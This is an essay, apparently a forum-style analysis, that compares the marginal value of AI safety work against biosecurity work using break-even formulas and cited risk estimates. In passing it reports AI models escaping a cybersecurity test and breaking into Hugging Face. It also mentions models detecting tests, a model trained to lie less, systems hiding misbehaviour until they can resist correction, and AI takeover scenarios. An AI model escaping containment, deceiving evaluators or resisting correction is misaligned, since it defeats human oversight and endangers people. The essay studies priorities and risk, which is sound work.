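Ajeya Cotra (2025) argued for a high R in *Ajeya's Quick takes* in October 2025. She estimated existential risk at 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, but still advised a number of generalists (people good at operations, conceptual research, writing and getting things done) to move from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. She wrote that biosecurity was more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that could "take a big bite out of the problem", and that such work was harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research.

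Her advice implies that R exceeds the threshold ratio for her estimates. Dividing that threshold by the ratio of resources shows how many times more a doubling of resources must achieve in biosecurity than in AI safety.

| Cotra's estimates | Threshold ratio | G ÷ F needed, by staff (6.9) | G ÷ F needed, by money (17.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 20%, biology 3% | 8.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| AI 30%, biology 3% | 13.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
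| AI 20%, biology 1% | 24.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| AI 30%, biology 1% | 42.4 | 6.2 | 2.4 |

An R of 42 is less extreme than it sounds, because much of it comes from the difference in size between the fields. Even by the staff count, doubling biosecurity would have to achieve only about six times as much as doubling AI safety, which is well within Kwa's limits. At the other end of her ranges, the two doublings could be almost equally effective.

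The advice doesn't show that R is this high for everyone. Cotra exempted people suited to machine learning research and anyone with a strong reason to care about how good the future with AI will be, so her case depends partly on f being low for the generalists she was addressing. She also wrote that biology was not her field and that she largely deferred to Snyder-Beattie on the size of the biological risk. He made a similar argument to 80,000 Hours, saying he thought the tractability and neglectedness of biosecurity could outweigh the difference in size between the risks, even compared with a 30% risk of extinction from AI.

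Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, asked in reply whether the 1–3% included pandemics that AI helps to cause. Cotra believed the figure covered people misusing AI but not misaligned systems releasing pathogens themselves. Since biodefence could also help against those systems, she thought her comparison somewhat favoured AI.

### What the biosecurity plan would cost

The work Cotra recommended includes detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilize air and surfaces. Snyder-Beattie's essay *The four pillars* presents these, together with medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs, as a hypothesis about how to defend against any engineered pathogen. The first three are mainly meant to allow time for the fourth. In the interview, Snyder-Beattie pointed out that the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks,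 while the most ambitious international target for developing a vaccine is 100 days.

The clearest costs are for masks. An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber or silicone mask that filters out about 99% of particles and lasts about 20 years in storage. *The four pillars* lists current prices of about $20 to $80. Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident that mass production could bring this down to $10, and hoped for $5. A stockpile of 30 million, meant for people who must go out to keep power and water running, would cost $300 million at $10 each, or $150 million at $5. He estimated that a mask for every person on Earth would cost about $100 billion if the price stayed near $10.

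How much risk this would remove is less clear. Rob Wiblin, the host, said in his introduction to the interview that Snyder-Beattie's team thinks the whole plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a 2026 forum post, gives an estimate of almost 95% without explaining its basis. Even the lower figure is a bold claim for a plan that nobody has tested.

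The middle of Cotra's ranges, 25% for AI and 2% for biology, gives a threshold ratio of 16.3. If the $300 million mask stockpile removed a tenth of biological risk, the same money spent on AI safety would have to remove 0.6% of misalignment risk to do as much good. Adding $300 million to the AI safety budget of $1.85 billion is about a fifth of a doubling, so the break-even value of F, the share of misalignment risk that a doubling would remove, is 2.8%. If the stockpile removed half of biological risk, the break-even value would be 14%. A donor who thinks F is 5% should therefore prefer AI safety in the first case and masks in the second.

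This is the value of one purchase, which can't be repeated indefinitely. ProEquip, a group that Coefficient Giving funds, is already working on a stockpile for essential workers in the United States. Once that is paid for, the next dollar has to go to something else, such as masks for another country. Most of Snyder-Beattie's budget in 2025 went to prevention, including screening DNA orders, so we can't infer from the price of masks what a typical biosecurity grant achieves.

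Prevention may have had one very cheap success. Some scientists had hoped to build mirror bacteria, organisms made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. After studying the danger, nearly all of those scientists agreed that nobody should build such bacteria. Snyder-Beattie guessed that this had cut the risk by a factor of two to four. He had previously put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1–2%, so even a halving would have removed at least half a percentage point of existential risk. But this success used up an unusually good opportunity, so it is better evidence about past work than about the next grant.

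### The 2017 estimate and Thorstad's criticism

Eight years earlier, Snyder-Beattie had published a far lower estimate of the risk reduction that money could buy. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated that bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $250 billion over a century. The World Bank had suggested that such measures would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed they would reduce existential risk by only 1%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures.

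They then divided the cost by the expected number of life-years saved. If humanity would otherwise last more than a million years with a population of 10 billion, extinction would cost about 10^16 life-years. For the probability of extinction, they used three rough models:

| Model | Chance of extinction over a century | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 |
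| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extrapolation from deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

In the second model, they assumed that one in 10,000 pandemics arising from such research would be an existential catastrophe, a number they called "somewhat arbitrary". They meant the results to be right only to within orders of magnitude. They concluded that preventing extinction was at least 100 times as cost-effective as preventing smaller biological attacks, even on the most conservative estimates.

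David Thorstad objected that the calculation ignored background risk. Preventing a pandemic this century doesn't secure a million years if something else may destroy humanity next century. He also objected that it applied the 1% reduction to every future century, when a program that runs for one century should be counted as reducing risk only in that century. Thorstad recalculated the figures with a total existential risk of 20% per century and a reduction in this century only. The result was $250 to $1,000 per life-year with the survey model and $35,000 to $100,000 with the extrapolation from wars and terrorism. His benchmark for the best charities that help people alive today was $50 to $200. The top of his survey range should be $10,000, because he entered the survey's lower estimate as 0.5% instead of 0.05%.

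Vasco Grilo replied that background risk matters much less if the danger is temporary. If total risk is 10% in each of the next three centuries and then falls to zero, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in this century still lowers the cumulative risk by 0.008 points. Thorstad agreed that his first two corrections shrink in that case.

As with Thorstad's argument about the value of the future, most of this dispute affects both fields alike, so it doesn't change the comparison with AI safety. But the assumed 1% reduction in risk for $250 billion matters for R. If that reduction is spread evenly over the spending, $1 billion removes 0.004% of biological risk. If doubling AI safety's 2026 budget removed only 1% of misalignment risk, an extra $1 billion would remove about 0.6%, roughly 150 times as large a fraction. Anyone who used the 2017 figure for the next dollar would have to think AI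 risk was tiny to prefer biosecurity. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie were pricing general health systems, and they expected there were far cheaper ways to reduce the extreme risks. If $100 billion of masks halved the risk, each dollar would remove 125 times as much risk as the 2017 figure implies, or 25 times as much if someone had to replace the masks every 20 years for a century. Most of the disagreement about g is therefore about which interventions the money buys.

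### Reasons to think R is low

Cotra's argument depends on useful AI safety work being hard to find, at least for generalists, but large funders are acting as if there is plenty. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving announced a single AI safety grant of $160 million in July 2026, and in September it invited proposals for new organizations that could eventually receive more than $200 million each. This is evidence only of what experienced grantmakers expect, but if a field can use such sums well, its returns may be falling more slowly than the logarithmic rule implies. The rule would then overstate the advantage of working in a smaller field.

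Alignment researchers can also get some feedback quickly, by changing how they train a model and measuring whether it deceives people less often in a test. No comparable experiment can show whether a country would survive an engineered pandemic. But a lower rate of deception doesn't translate directly into a value of F, particularly when models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Measurable progress on today's systems may also remove little of the risk from much more capable ones.

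There are more specific reasons to doubt that G is large. 80,000 Hours called catastrophic biological risk only "moderately tractable" in its older profile, because the danger has many sources and no single measure addresses them all. Snyder-Beattie acknowledges weak points in his own plan. When he gave the interview, he had never worn one of the respirators for a full working week. Disinfectant vapours that kill 99.99% of airborne pathogens in a sealed room might reduce them only thirtyfold in a real building, where air moves in and out. The detection program he funds expected to detect a stealthy pathogen by the time 1% of a population had caught it, which he called "not very good". Detecting it ten times earlier could cost about ten times as much.

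The worst scenarios are also the hardest to defend against. If mirror bacteria spread through soil and air, a mask that stops 99% of particles might not be enough, and people would also need protected buildings and new sources of food. During the Cold War, Soviet planners intended to use biological weapons after a nuclear strike. Snyder-Beattie said his plan is not robust to that kind of combined attack, though stored masks would still help. These cases probably make up a larger share of existential risk than of pandemic risk in general, so a plan that works against most pandemics could remove a much smaller share of b.

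If these doubts are right and doubling biosecurity work achieves only a third as much as doubling AI safety work, the staff counts give an R of 2.3. With biological risk at 1 in 30, the break-even probability is then 7.3%, compared with 19.2% if the two doublings are equally effective.

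## Why a very low misalignment estimate favours biosecurity

If R is 3 and biological risk is 1 in 30, the break-even probability is 9.4%. Many people put the probability of misalignment well below that. On those inputs, biosecurity is the better choice for them, and its lead over AI safety work grows quickly as their estimate falls.

In the table, a unit of work is assumed to remove 1% of the misalignment risk or 3% of the biological risk. A unit of AI safety work therefore takes 0.1 percentage points off a 10% misalignment risk, but only 0.01 points off a 1% risk. The gain from biosecurity work changes little between these two cases, because the misalignment risk, a, affects it only through the survival discount, which rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

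| Misalignment probability (a) | Gain from AI safety work | Gain from biosecurity work | AI safety gain ÷ biosecurity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7 in 10,000 | 9.0 in 10,000 | 1.07 |
| 5% | 4.8 in 10,000 | 9.5 in 10,000 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 1.0 in 10,000 | 9.9 in 10,000 | 0.10 |

The threshold ratio at a 1% misalignment estimate is 0.29, so someone with that estimate should prefer biosecurity even if it is only half as tractable as AI safety. This holds only if the estimate is low compared with biological risk, but some forecasts are low for both. With a at 1%, b at 0.1% and R at 3, AI safety work still does more than three times as much good as biosecurity work.

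The table also assumes that f stays the same as a falls. *Success without dignity*, a 2023 essay, suggests a way to check this. It places humanity on a "logistic success curve", where extra effort helps most when the outcome is most uncertain. On such a curve, each unit of work cuts the odds of catastrophe by the same proportion, so the fall in a is proportional to a × (1 − a). A unit therefore does about 25 times as much good at 50% as at 1%. But f is the fall in a divided by a, so it is proportional to 1 − a and changes by only a tenth between a = 10% and a = 1%. Holding f fixed is a fair default for low estimates, though f can still depend on why someone's estimate is low.

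### If alignment turns out to be easy

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that language models learn what people consider good and bad from their training text, and that they get better at following their developers' intentions as they become more capable. He cites an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave rewarded a model for passing a lie detector that read its internal activity. The model's lying rate fell from 25% to 5%, and the detector kept working without updates. Garriga-Alonso expects each aligned model to help align a slightly more capable successor.

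Transformer also reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If we use those figures for a and keep biological risk at 1 in 30, the threshold ratio falls from between 19 and 29 to between 1.5 and 2.5. Someone who made the same change and thinks R is 3 should switch from AI safety to biosecurity.

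A smaller a already accounts for an easy problem needing less extra work, so f should not be lowered for the same reason. Suppose alignment is hard in 10% of futures, and half of those end in catastrophe, so a is 5%. If a unit of work prevents one in a hundred of these catastrophes, f is 1%. Lowering the share of futures in which alignment is hard to 2% reduces a to 1% but leaves f at 1%. The value of f falls only if extra work is worse at preventing the catastrophes that remain.

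Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many current methods to start breaking down once they are. If existing methods can handle today's faults, most of the remaining risk comes from superhuman models, and another person testing today's chatbots may remove little of it.

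Older estimates show the same pattern. In 2020, Rohin Shah summarized interviews with four researchers, including himself, who were optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default". Shah put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at about 90%, even without additional work by longtermists. He expected problems to show up early and developers to fix them, since nobody wants to build an unaligned system. But he put the chance of such a catastrophe at 70% if AI advanced in a sudden jump, though he was much less sure of that number. Research on faults that developers would notice and fix anyway would have done little to reduce the risk from a sudden jump.

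If this halves f, R doubles from 3 to 6 and the break-even probability rises from 9.4% to 17.1%. Someone who puts the probability of misalignment at 5% would then get a quarter as much from AI safety as from biosecurity.

A low estimate can also go with a high f. Paul Christiano, another of the four, thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could cut this to 5% because so few people were working on it. If that took five doublings of the field, each doubling would remove about 13% of the remaining risk. The field has grown a lot since then, so Christiano's figure is a poor guide to how much risk another dollar would remove.

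Garriga-Alonso's claim is also about additional work. He credited Anthropic's researchers with much of the progress and thought the world would be in terrible shape if everyone in the field quit. That is consistent with an f close to zero, because existing work can be essential even if adding to it achieves little.

### Work that companies would pay for anyway

AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe, since a model that harms people can damage the brand and bring lawsuits or regulation. In an equilibrium model from a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a company funds safety until another dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on making its models more capable. If a donor pays for safety work that the company wanted, the company can spend less on that work itself. The donor's effect on misalignment risk is then close to zero, or slightly negative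 if the company spends the savings on racing its rivals.

These incentives grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published a month later, OpenAI set out steps to strengthen its own security, monitoring and alignment.

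If companies would otherwise have done 80% of the AI safety work a donor pays for, f falls to a fifth of its former value, R rises from 3 to 15, and the break-even probability rises from 9.4% to 34.1%. Biosecurity donations can be redundant too, since buying masks that a government would have bought anyway removes no risk. R therefore rises only if a larger share of donor-funded work would have happened anyway in AI safety than in biosecurity.

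The forum post describes a similar cycle in public concern. Visible failures alarm companies and governments, which put more effort into safety, and the alarm fades as failures become rarer. Donors who prevent a small failure may therefore only prevent the safety effort it would have prompted. The post suggests that prevention could even be slightly harmful while AI systems are still too weak to take over, because a severe scare might lead to a treaty. Counting on such a scare is a gamble because it assumes that people can contain the failure and that governments will respond sensibly.

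Commercial pressure is also much weaker for some kinds of safety work. Companies have good reason to fix faults that customers, courts and regulators can see, but a system that behaved well until it could resist correction would prompt no lawsuits before then. The post recommends that donors fund policy advocacy and research on how countries could verify a treaty. It also says that safety teams inside companies still need people who care about existential risk, partly so that companies don't fix problems only superficially. A donor who expects companies to do the routine safety work should compare biosecurity with these options, for which f may not have fallen at all.

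### If powerful AI seems far away

The economist Robin Hanson, also interviewed for the 2020 series, expected AI to progress gradually, probably over centuries. According to Rohin Shah's summary, Hanson wanted perhaps a hundred people to pay attention to AI safety, but thought most effort would be wasted until the problem became clearer or researchers had a concrete design to work on.

On this view, AI safety work done now is early but still useful. Suppose it removes only a quarter as much of the risk as the same work would later. R is then 12 now and 3 later, and today's break-even probability is 29.3%. A donor could fund biosecurity now and save money for later AI safety work, but a researcher can't save working years.

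A later arrival of powerful AI also doesn't by itself make the misalignment probability *a* small. The measure is whether humanity keeps its long-term future, so a misalignment catastrophe in 2150 counts as much as one in 2050. Someone who puts the risk at 1% only because they don't expect powerful AI this century has left out the risk from later centuries.

The belief that powerful AI is far off is a weak reason for a low estimate in 2026. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes exponential growth in capabilities, which may now be speeding up as AI helps to develop AI. It also finds that more capable models are better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

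### If the estimate relies on other people's work

Ord's risk estimates allow for a substantial response to the dangers, and he wrote that they would have been much higher if he had assumed business as usual. An estimate of *a* made in this way depends on how certain that response is.

Suppose the misalignment risk is 2% if other people do the expected work and 20% if they don't, and there is a 90% chance that they do. Then a is 3.8%, and more than half of that comes from futures where the work doesn't happen. An extra unit would also achieve more in those futures, because the field would be smaller. If it removes 1% of the risk when the field is large and 5% when it is small, f averages 3.1%. With g at 3%, R is just under 1 and the break-even probability is 3.2%, so AI safety is slightly better. Someone who assumed the expected work was certain to happen would use an f of 1%, get a break-even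 of 9.4%, and choose biosecurity.

The range could be far wider than 2% to 20%. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the scenario with the most effort and political will, and at 75% in one with almost no dedicated effort. With biological risk at 1 in 30, the threshold ratio is about 2 in the first case and 87 in the second. Greenblatt wrote, as quoted in Transformer, that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* is more optimistic and argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but he too thinks people have to keep working on it.

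### Benefits that do not depend on misalignment

The main argument against moving to biosecurity is that AI work can do good even if misalignment is very unlikely. It might stop people from misusing AI or keep a small group from using it to seize permanent power. It might also help a civilization with well-aligned AI use it wisely. Even Garriga-Alonso, who expects alignment by default, wants people to ensure that nobody becomes "God-Emperor Forever". His list of problems to work on also includes bioterrorism and the welfare of digital minds, and he supports investment in faster biodefence.

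These benefits add a constant, v, to the AI side:

gain from AI safety work = f × a × (1 − b) + v

Setting this equal to the gain from biosecurity work and solving for a gives:

break-even a = (g × b − v) ÷ (f × (1 − b) + g × b)

The next table keeps b at 1 in 30, f at 1% and g at 3%.

| Other benefits of a unit of AI work (v) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 7.5% |
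| 5 in 10,000 | 4.7% |
| 9 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 0% |

In the last row, the other benefits are as large as everything the biosecurity work could achieve, so AI work is at least as good however unlikely misalignment is.

A v of 2 in 10,000 is plausible for some work. If there were a 2% chance that somebody would use obedient AI systems to impose a permanent dictatorship, a unit of work that removed 1% of that risk would reach that value. Misuse is slightly different, because a pandemic that a terrorist causes with AI help counts towards b. Training models to refuse requests for such help would add 1 in 10,000 to v if it removed 0.3% of the biological risk. Making good futures better doesn't raise the chance of survival, so counting that benefit means giving up the strict survival measure. Making every surviving future 0.02% more valuable would be worth roughly as much as a v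 of 2 in 10,000.

When misalignment is unlikely, though, aligned AI systems will probably be available to do some of this work later. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* argues that people overstate this point when they apply it to preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, and gives the race between AI labs as a problem that would be hard to hand over to AI. Concentrated power is probably another, since a system that does whatever its owner wants would help an owner who wants to take over. The argument also applies to biosecurity, because aligned systems could design vaccines, so anyone who uses it to reduce v should also reduce g where it applies.

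Eli Lifland raised these other benefits in October 2025, in reply to Ajeya Cotra's advice that generalists should consider moving from AI to biosecurity. He objected that comparing percentages of existential risk leaves out the value of making a future with AI go better, and asked whether Cotra had counted coups carried out with AI. He also favoured, as a general rule, working on whatever will most determine the future, especially if it may arrive soon.

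Cotra replied that people who care about these things and are well suited to working on them have a much stronger reason than most to stay in AI. But she thought the "vast bulk" of generalists in AI were working on takeover by AI systems and on more mundane misuse, which she considered fairly directly comparable with biosecurity. If she is right, v is small for most of the people she was advising, though it could be large for a specialist in preventing coups. She didn't say whether her estimate of AI risk included coups. If it did, including them in v would count them twice.

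How much v matters depends on the size of a. At the middle of Cotra's ranges, 25% for AI and 2% for biology, and with R at 20, biosecurity is the better choice, but AI work would match it if its other benefits were worth 22% as much as its effect on misalignment. With misalignment at 1%, biological risk at 1 in 30 and R at 3, those benefits would have to be worth about nine times as much as the effect on misalignment. Work on everyday misuse is unlikely to be worth that much, though work to prevent a permanent dictatorship might be.

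## When a very high misalignment estimate narrows AI safety's lead

People often argue that someone who is 95% or 99% sure that misaligned AI will destroy humanity's future should work on a problem they can still affect, because nothing they do about AI is likely to help. Some commenters in forum debates think the most pessimistic researchers should leave the field on the basis of their own views.

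A high estimate of a can favor biosecurity only if AI safety work also becomes much less effective as a rises. The size of a alone, which was enough to make the case at low estimates, isn't enough here because a larger a raises the gain from AI safety work and lowers the gain from biosecurity work.

### What near-certain doom does to biosecurity

The survival discount is severe for anyone nearly certain of doom. In an example from a forum discussion, there is a 1% chance that a pandemic ends humanity in 2030 and, if it doesn't, a 99% chance that AI does so in 2040. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.99%. Eliminating the biological risk raises this to 1%. Without the AI risk, the same work would raise survival from 99% to 100%, a gain a hundred times as large.

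Reducing the AI risk by one percentage point instead, from 99% to 98%, would raise the chance of survival from 0.99% to 1.98%. That is 99 times as much good as removing the whole biological risk. Preventing the 2030 pandemic would still give everyone alive another ten years, which is worth a great deal, but a measure based on the long-term future leaves that benefit out.

Fin Moorhouse, a researcher who had co-written a paper on preparing for advanced AI, used this discount in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter had objected that AI takeover matters more than every other challenge in the paper, because the others arise only if humans stay in control. Moorhouse agreed that anyone who thinks takeover is overwhelmingly likely should focus on preventing it. But he asked the commenter to compare two people, one who puts the risk of takeover at 60% and one who puts it at 1%,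 who both consider preventing takeover and working on the other challenges equally tractable and neglected. Preventing takeover is 60 times as important to the first person as to the second, and other work is 40/99, or about 0.4, times as valuable.

Moorhouse offered this as a reason to think the disagreement was less sharp than it seemed, since other work keeps 40% of its value. But takeover work also becomes 60 times as valuable, so the ratio between the two grows about 150-fold. The commenter put the risk of takeover at about 90%. Compared with a 1% risk, other work then has a tenth of the value, and the ratio is about 890 times as large.

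Moorhouse pointed out that a car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin all the other preparations, yet nobody should spend the whole wedding budget on car safety. The commenter thought crashes were too unlikely for this to be a fair comparison. He suggested a couple about to be parted because one of them is joining a mission to Mars, which half the engineers on the guest list expect to be fatal. He thought this couple should surely spend the wedding budget on stopping the mission. That depends on whether the money could stop it. Moorhouse had already said that tractability matters as well as likelihood, and when a is high, tractability is the only factor in this comparison that can favor biosecurity.

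The discount applies to pandemic prevention as it does to the work Moorhouse had in mind, but biodefence that also stopped some AI catastrophes would be discounted less.

### Three assumptions about tractability

Someone with a high misalignment estimate should therefore prefer biosecurity only if they think f, the fraction of misalignment risk that a unit of AI safety work removes, is extremely small. Suppose a unit of biosecurity work removes 3% of a biological risk of 1 in 30. If someone puts misalignment at 50%, a unit of AI safety work has to remove about 0.1% of that risk to do as much good. At 99%, it has to remove only about 0.001%.

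Still, f probably does fall as estimates rise. People who expect doom usually think alignment is hard, and a unit of work removes a smaller share of a hard problem than of an easy one. The question is how fast it falls. AI safety's lead, meaning its gain divided by the gain from biosecurity work, takes a different form under each of three simple assumptions:

- if f is the same for every a, lead = a ÷ (1 − a) × (1 − b) ÷ (R × b)
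- if f falls in proportion to (1 − a), lead = a × (1 − b) ÷ (R × b)
- if f falls in proportion to (1 − a)², lead = a × (1 − a) × (1 − b) ÷ (R × b)

R here is g divided by the value of f when a is close to zero. The table uses an R of 3 and a biological risk of 1 in 30. Biosecurity is the better choice wherever AI safety's lead is below 1.

| Misalignment probability (a) | Lead if f is constant | Lead if f falls with (1 − a) | Lead if f falls with (1 − a)² |
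|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 29 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 87 | 8.7 | 0.87 |
| 99% | 957 | 9.6 | 0.10 |

The break-even formula assumes that a unit of AI safety work removes the same fraction f of misalignment risk, however high that risk is. AI safety's lead then grows with the odds of misalignment and has no upper limit. This assumption is hard to believe when misalignment is almost certain. If the risk is 99%, removing 1% of it roughly doubles humanity's chance of survival, from 1% to about 2%, and few pessimists would expect that of an ordinary grant.

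If f falls in proportion to (1 − a), as it does on the logistic success curve, the survival discount and the fall in tractability cancel out. AI safety's lead then grows only with a and levels off just below 9.7. The break-even probability rises only slightly, from 9.4% to 10.3%, though AI safety could never outrank biosecurity if R were above 29.

AI safety work is easy to underrate on such a curve. If a large alignment breakthrough cut an optimist's estimate of misalignment from 20% to 10% and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%, it would remove half of the risk the optimist sees but only about a hundredth of the risk the pessimist sees. Yet it would double the pessimist's chance of survival, from 1% to 2%, while raising the optimist's by an eighth, from 80% to 90%. Eliminating a biological risk of 1 in 30 would raise either person's chance of survival by only about 3.4% in relative terms. The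 pessimist therefore has more reason than the optimist to prefer the breakthrough to biosecurity.

Only under the squared assumption does near-certain doom favour biosecurity. AI safety then wins if:

a × (1 − a) > R × b ÷ (1 − b)

The left side reaches its maximum of a quarter when a is 50%, and shrinks towards zero as a approaches 0% or 100%. AI safety is therefore the better choice only for estimates within a range, which narrows as biosecurity becomes more tractable.

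| R | Misalignment estimates that favour AI safety, if f falls with (1 − a)² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% to 96.4% |
| 3 | 11.7% to 88.3% |
| 5 | 22.1% to 77.9% |
| 7.25 | none (a tie at 50%) |
| above 7.25 | none |

Similarly, in computer security, a company may do best to protect its moderately vulnerable data, because the most vulnerable data can cost too much to secure.

More generally, a higher estimate narrows AI safety's lead only if f × a falls by a larger proportion than (1 − a). When a is already near 1, it has little room to grow, so the condition is essentially that the tractability of alignment work, f, falls by a larger proportion than the chance of surviving AI. If an estimate rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of survival falls tenfold, and f must fall more than elevenfold for the lead to narrow.

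### How fast tractability might fall

No one has measured how f changes with a, but models of how safety work reduces risk suggest some possibilities. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research passes some unknown threshold. If beliefs about the threshold follow a logistic distribution, they produce the logistic success curve, and f falls in proportion to (1 − a). If they follow a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, f falls more slowly. The lead for a person at 95% is then about 0.26 times the lead for a person at 50%, compared with 0.19 times on the logistic curve.

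AI safety's lead can shrink if a person's distribution over the difficulty of alignment has a fat tail at the easy end. They expect alignment to be far out of reach, but leave a small chance that it is so easy that almost any effort will succeed. Most of the probability they give to success then comes from cases where another unit of research makes no difference.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI lab that divides its computing power among safety research, customers and the development of stronger models. One policy moves computing power from customers to safety research, with relatively more of it early on. The policy cuts the probability of losing control of AI to 51% if it would otherwise be 75%, and to 14% if it would otherwise be 25%.

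The policy removes 44% of a 25% risk and 32% of a 75% risk, so by this measure it is less effective when the risk is high. But it raises the chance of survival by about 15% in the first case, from 75% to 86%, and nearly doubles it in the second, from 25% to 49%. AI safety's lead over a given piece of biosecurity work would therefore be about 6.5 times as large at 75% risk as at 25% risk. It would be nine times as large if f were constant, and three times as large if f fell in proportion to (1 − a).

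These results follow from the way Gan represents risk. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, if one hasn't happened already. Adding it up over the dangerous period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A 75% risk corresponds to an H of about 1.39, and a 25% risk to about 0.29. The policy removes nearly half of H in both cases. Removing a given share of H improves the chance of survival more when H is large. Because H has no upper limit, the lead never levels off. It would be about 6.6 times as large at a 99% risk as at a 50% risk.

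But this is weak evidence against the pessimists, because the model assumes that knowledge from safety research reduces every later hazard by the same proportion, however dangerous the situation is, which is what they doubt. Gan takes the 75% figure, and the effect of extra time on it, from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that extra time removes the same proportion of the hazard in the 25% case. The model also compares large policies, so its percentages aren't estimates of what another million dollars would do. It still shows that f can fall noticeably as a rises while AI safety's lead grows.

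### Very hard problems and impossible ones

Someone who thinks current researchers have no idea how to solve alignment needs a model that allows for failure. Owen Cotton-Barratt built one for problems whose difficulty nobody knows to within a factor of ten, such as nuclear fusion or the design of a superintelligent machine.

The derivation appears in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. A problem has a fixed difficulty, D. It stays unsolved until people have put D resources into it, and at that point they have solved it completely. D could be anything from a small amount, x, to a very large one, y, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. The chance that people have solved the problem by the time they have spent z is then:

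ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that the next unit of resources solves the problem is the slope of this curve, 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x)). If people have already spent z without success, they can rule out every difficulty below z, which leaves the range from z to y. The chance then becomes 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ z)).

So far this assumes that spending y would certainly be enough. A commenter asked about tasks that might be impossible, giving a levitation spell as the example, and Cotton-Barratt replied that the value of working on such a task is its value if it were possible, multiplied by the probability that it is. In the version Cotton-Barratt used for setting priorities, the marginal chance of success is therefore:

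p ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ z))

Here z is the amount spent so far, y is a much larger amount, and p is the probability of success by the time spending reaches y. If a field has spent $1 billion and has a 50% chance of success by the time it has spent $100 billion, the next $1 million has about a 1 in 9,200 chance of solving the problem.

In this formula, a problem being very hard lowers the marginal chance of success much less than its being impossible. If a pessimist spreads the same p over a range that reaches 10,000 times current spending instead of 100 times, the logarithm doubles and the marginal chance halves. Cotton-Barratt thinks this part of the formula will seldom change an answer by much more than a factor of ten. But the marginal chance is also directly proportional to p, which is close to zero for something like a perpetual motion machine. Cotton-Barratt says this "will kill the tractability".

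The model needs one adjustment for AI because alignment has a deadline. Let z be all the alignment work people will do before powerful AI arrives, and let p be the probability that z is not enough but some amount up to y would have been.

Two people agree on everything except whether alignment is possible. The first is sure that it is, and puts the misalignment probability at 50% and p at 40%. The second thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is impossible, in which case AI destroys humanity's future. The second person's misalignment probability is therefore 90% plus half of the remaining 10%, or 95%, and their p is a tenth of 40%, or 4%.

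Suppose y is 100 times z, and a donor could spend the same money either increasing z by 1% or removing 3% of a 1-in-30 biological risk. The last row of the table adds a third person, who also puts the probability of misalignment at 95% but whose p is only 1%.

| Beliefs | Gain from AI safety work | Gain from biosecurity work | AI safety's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 50%, p = 40% | 8.4 in 10,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 | 1.7 |
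| a = 95%, p = 4% | 0.84 in 10,000 | 0.50 in 10,000 | 1.7 |
| a = 95%, p = 1% | 0.21 in 10,000 | 0.50 in 10,000 | 0.4 |

The first two people should make the same choice. If alignment is probably impossible, AI safety work is only a tenth as valuable, but so is biosecurity work, because AI would destroy whatever biosecurity work saved. Futures in which alignment is impossible therefore don't affect the comparison, and the two people agree about the other futures.

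The person with a p of 1% should choose biosecurity, because the lead is only a quarter as large. This person is as likely to survive as the second person, but thinks their survival depends much less on extra research. Similarly, if a person at 50% has a p of 40%, the squared assumption would give a person at 95% a p of about 0.8%.

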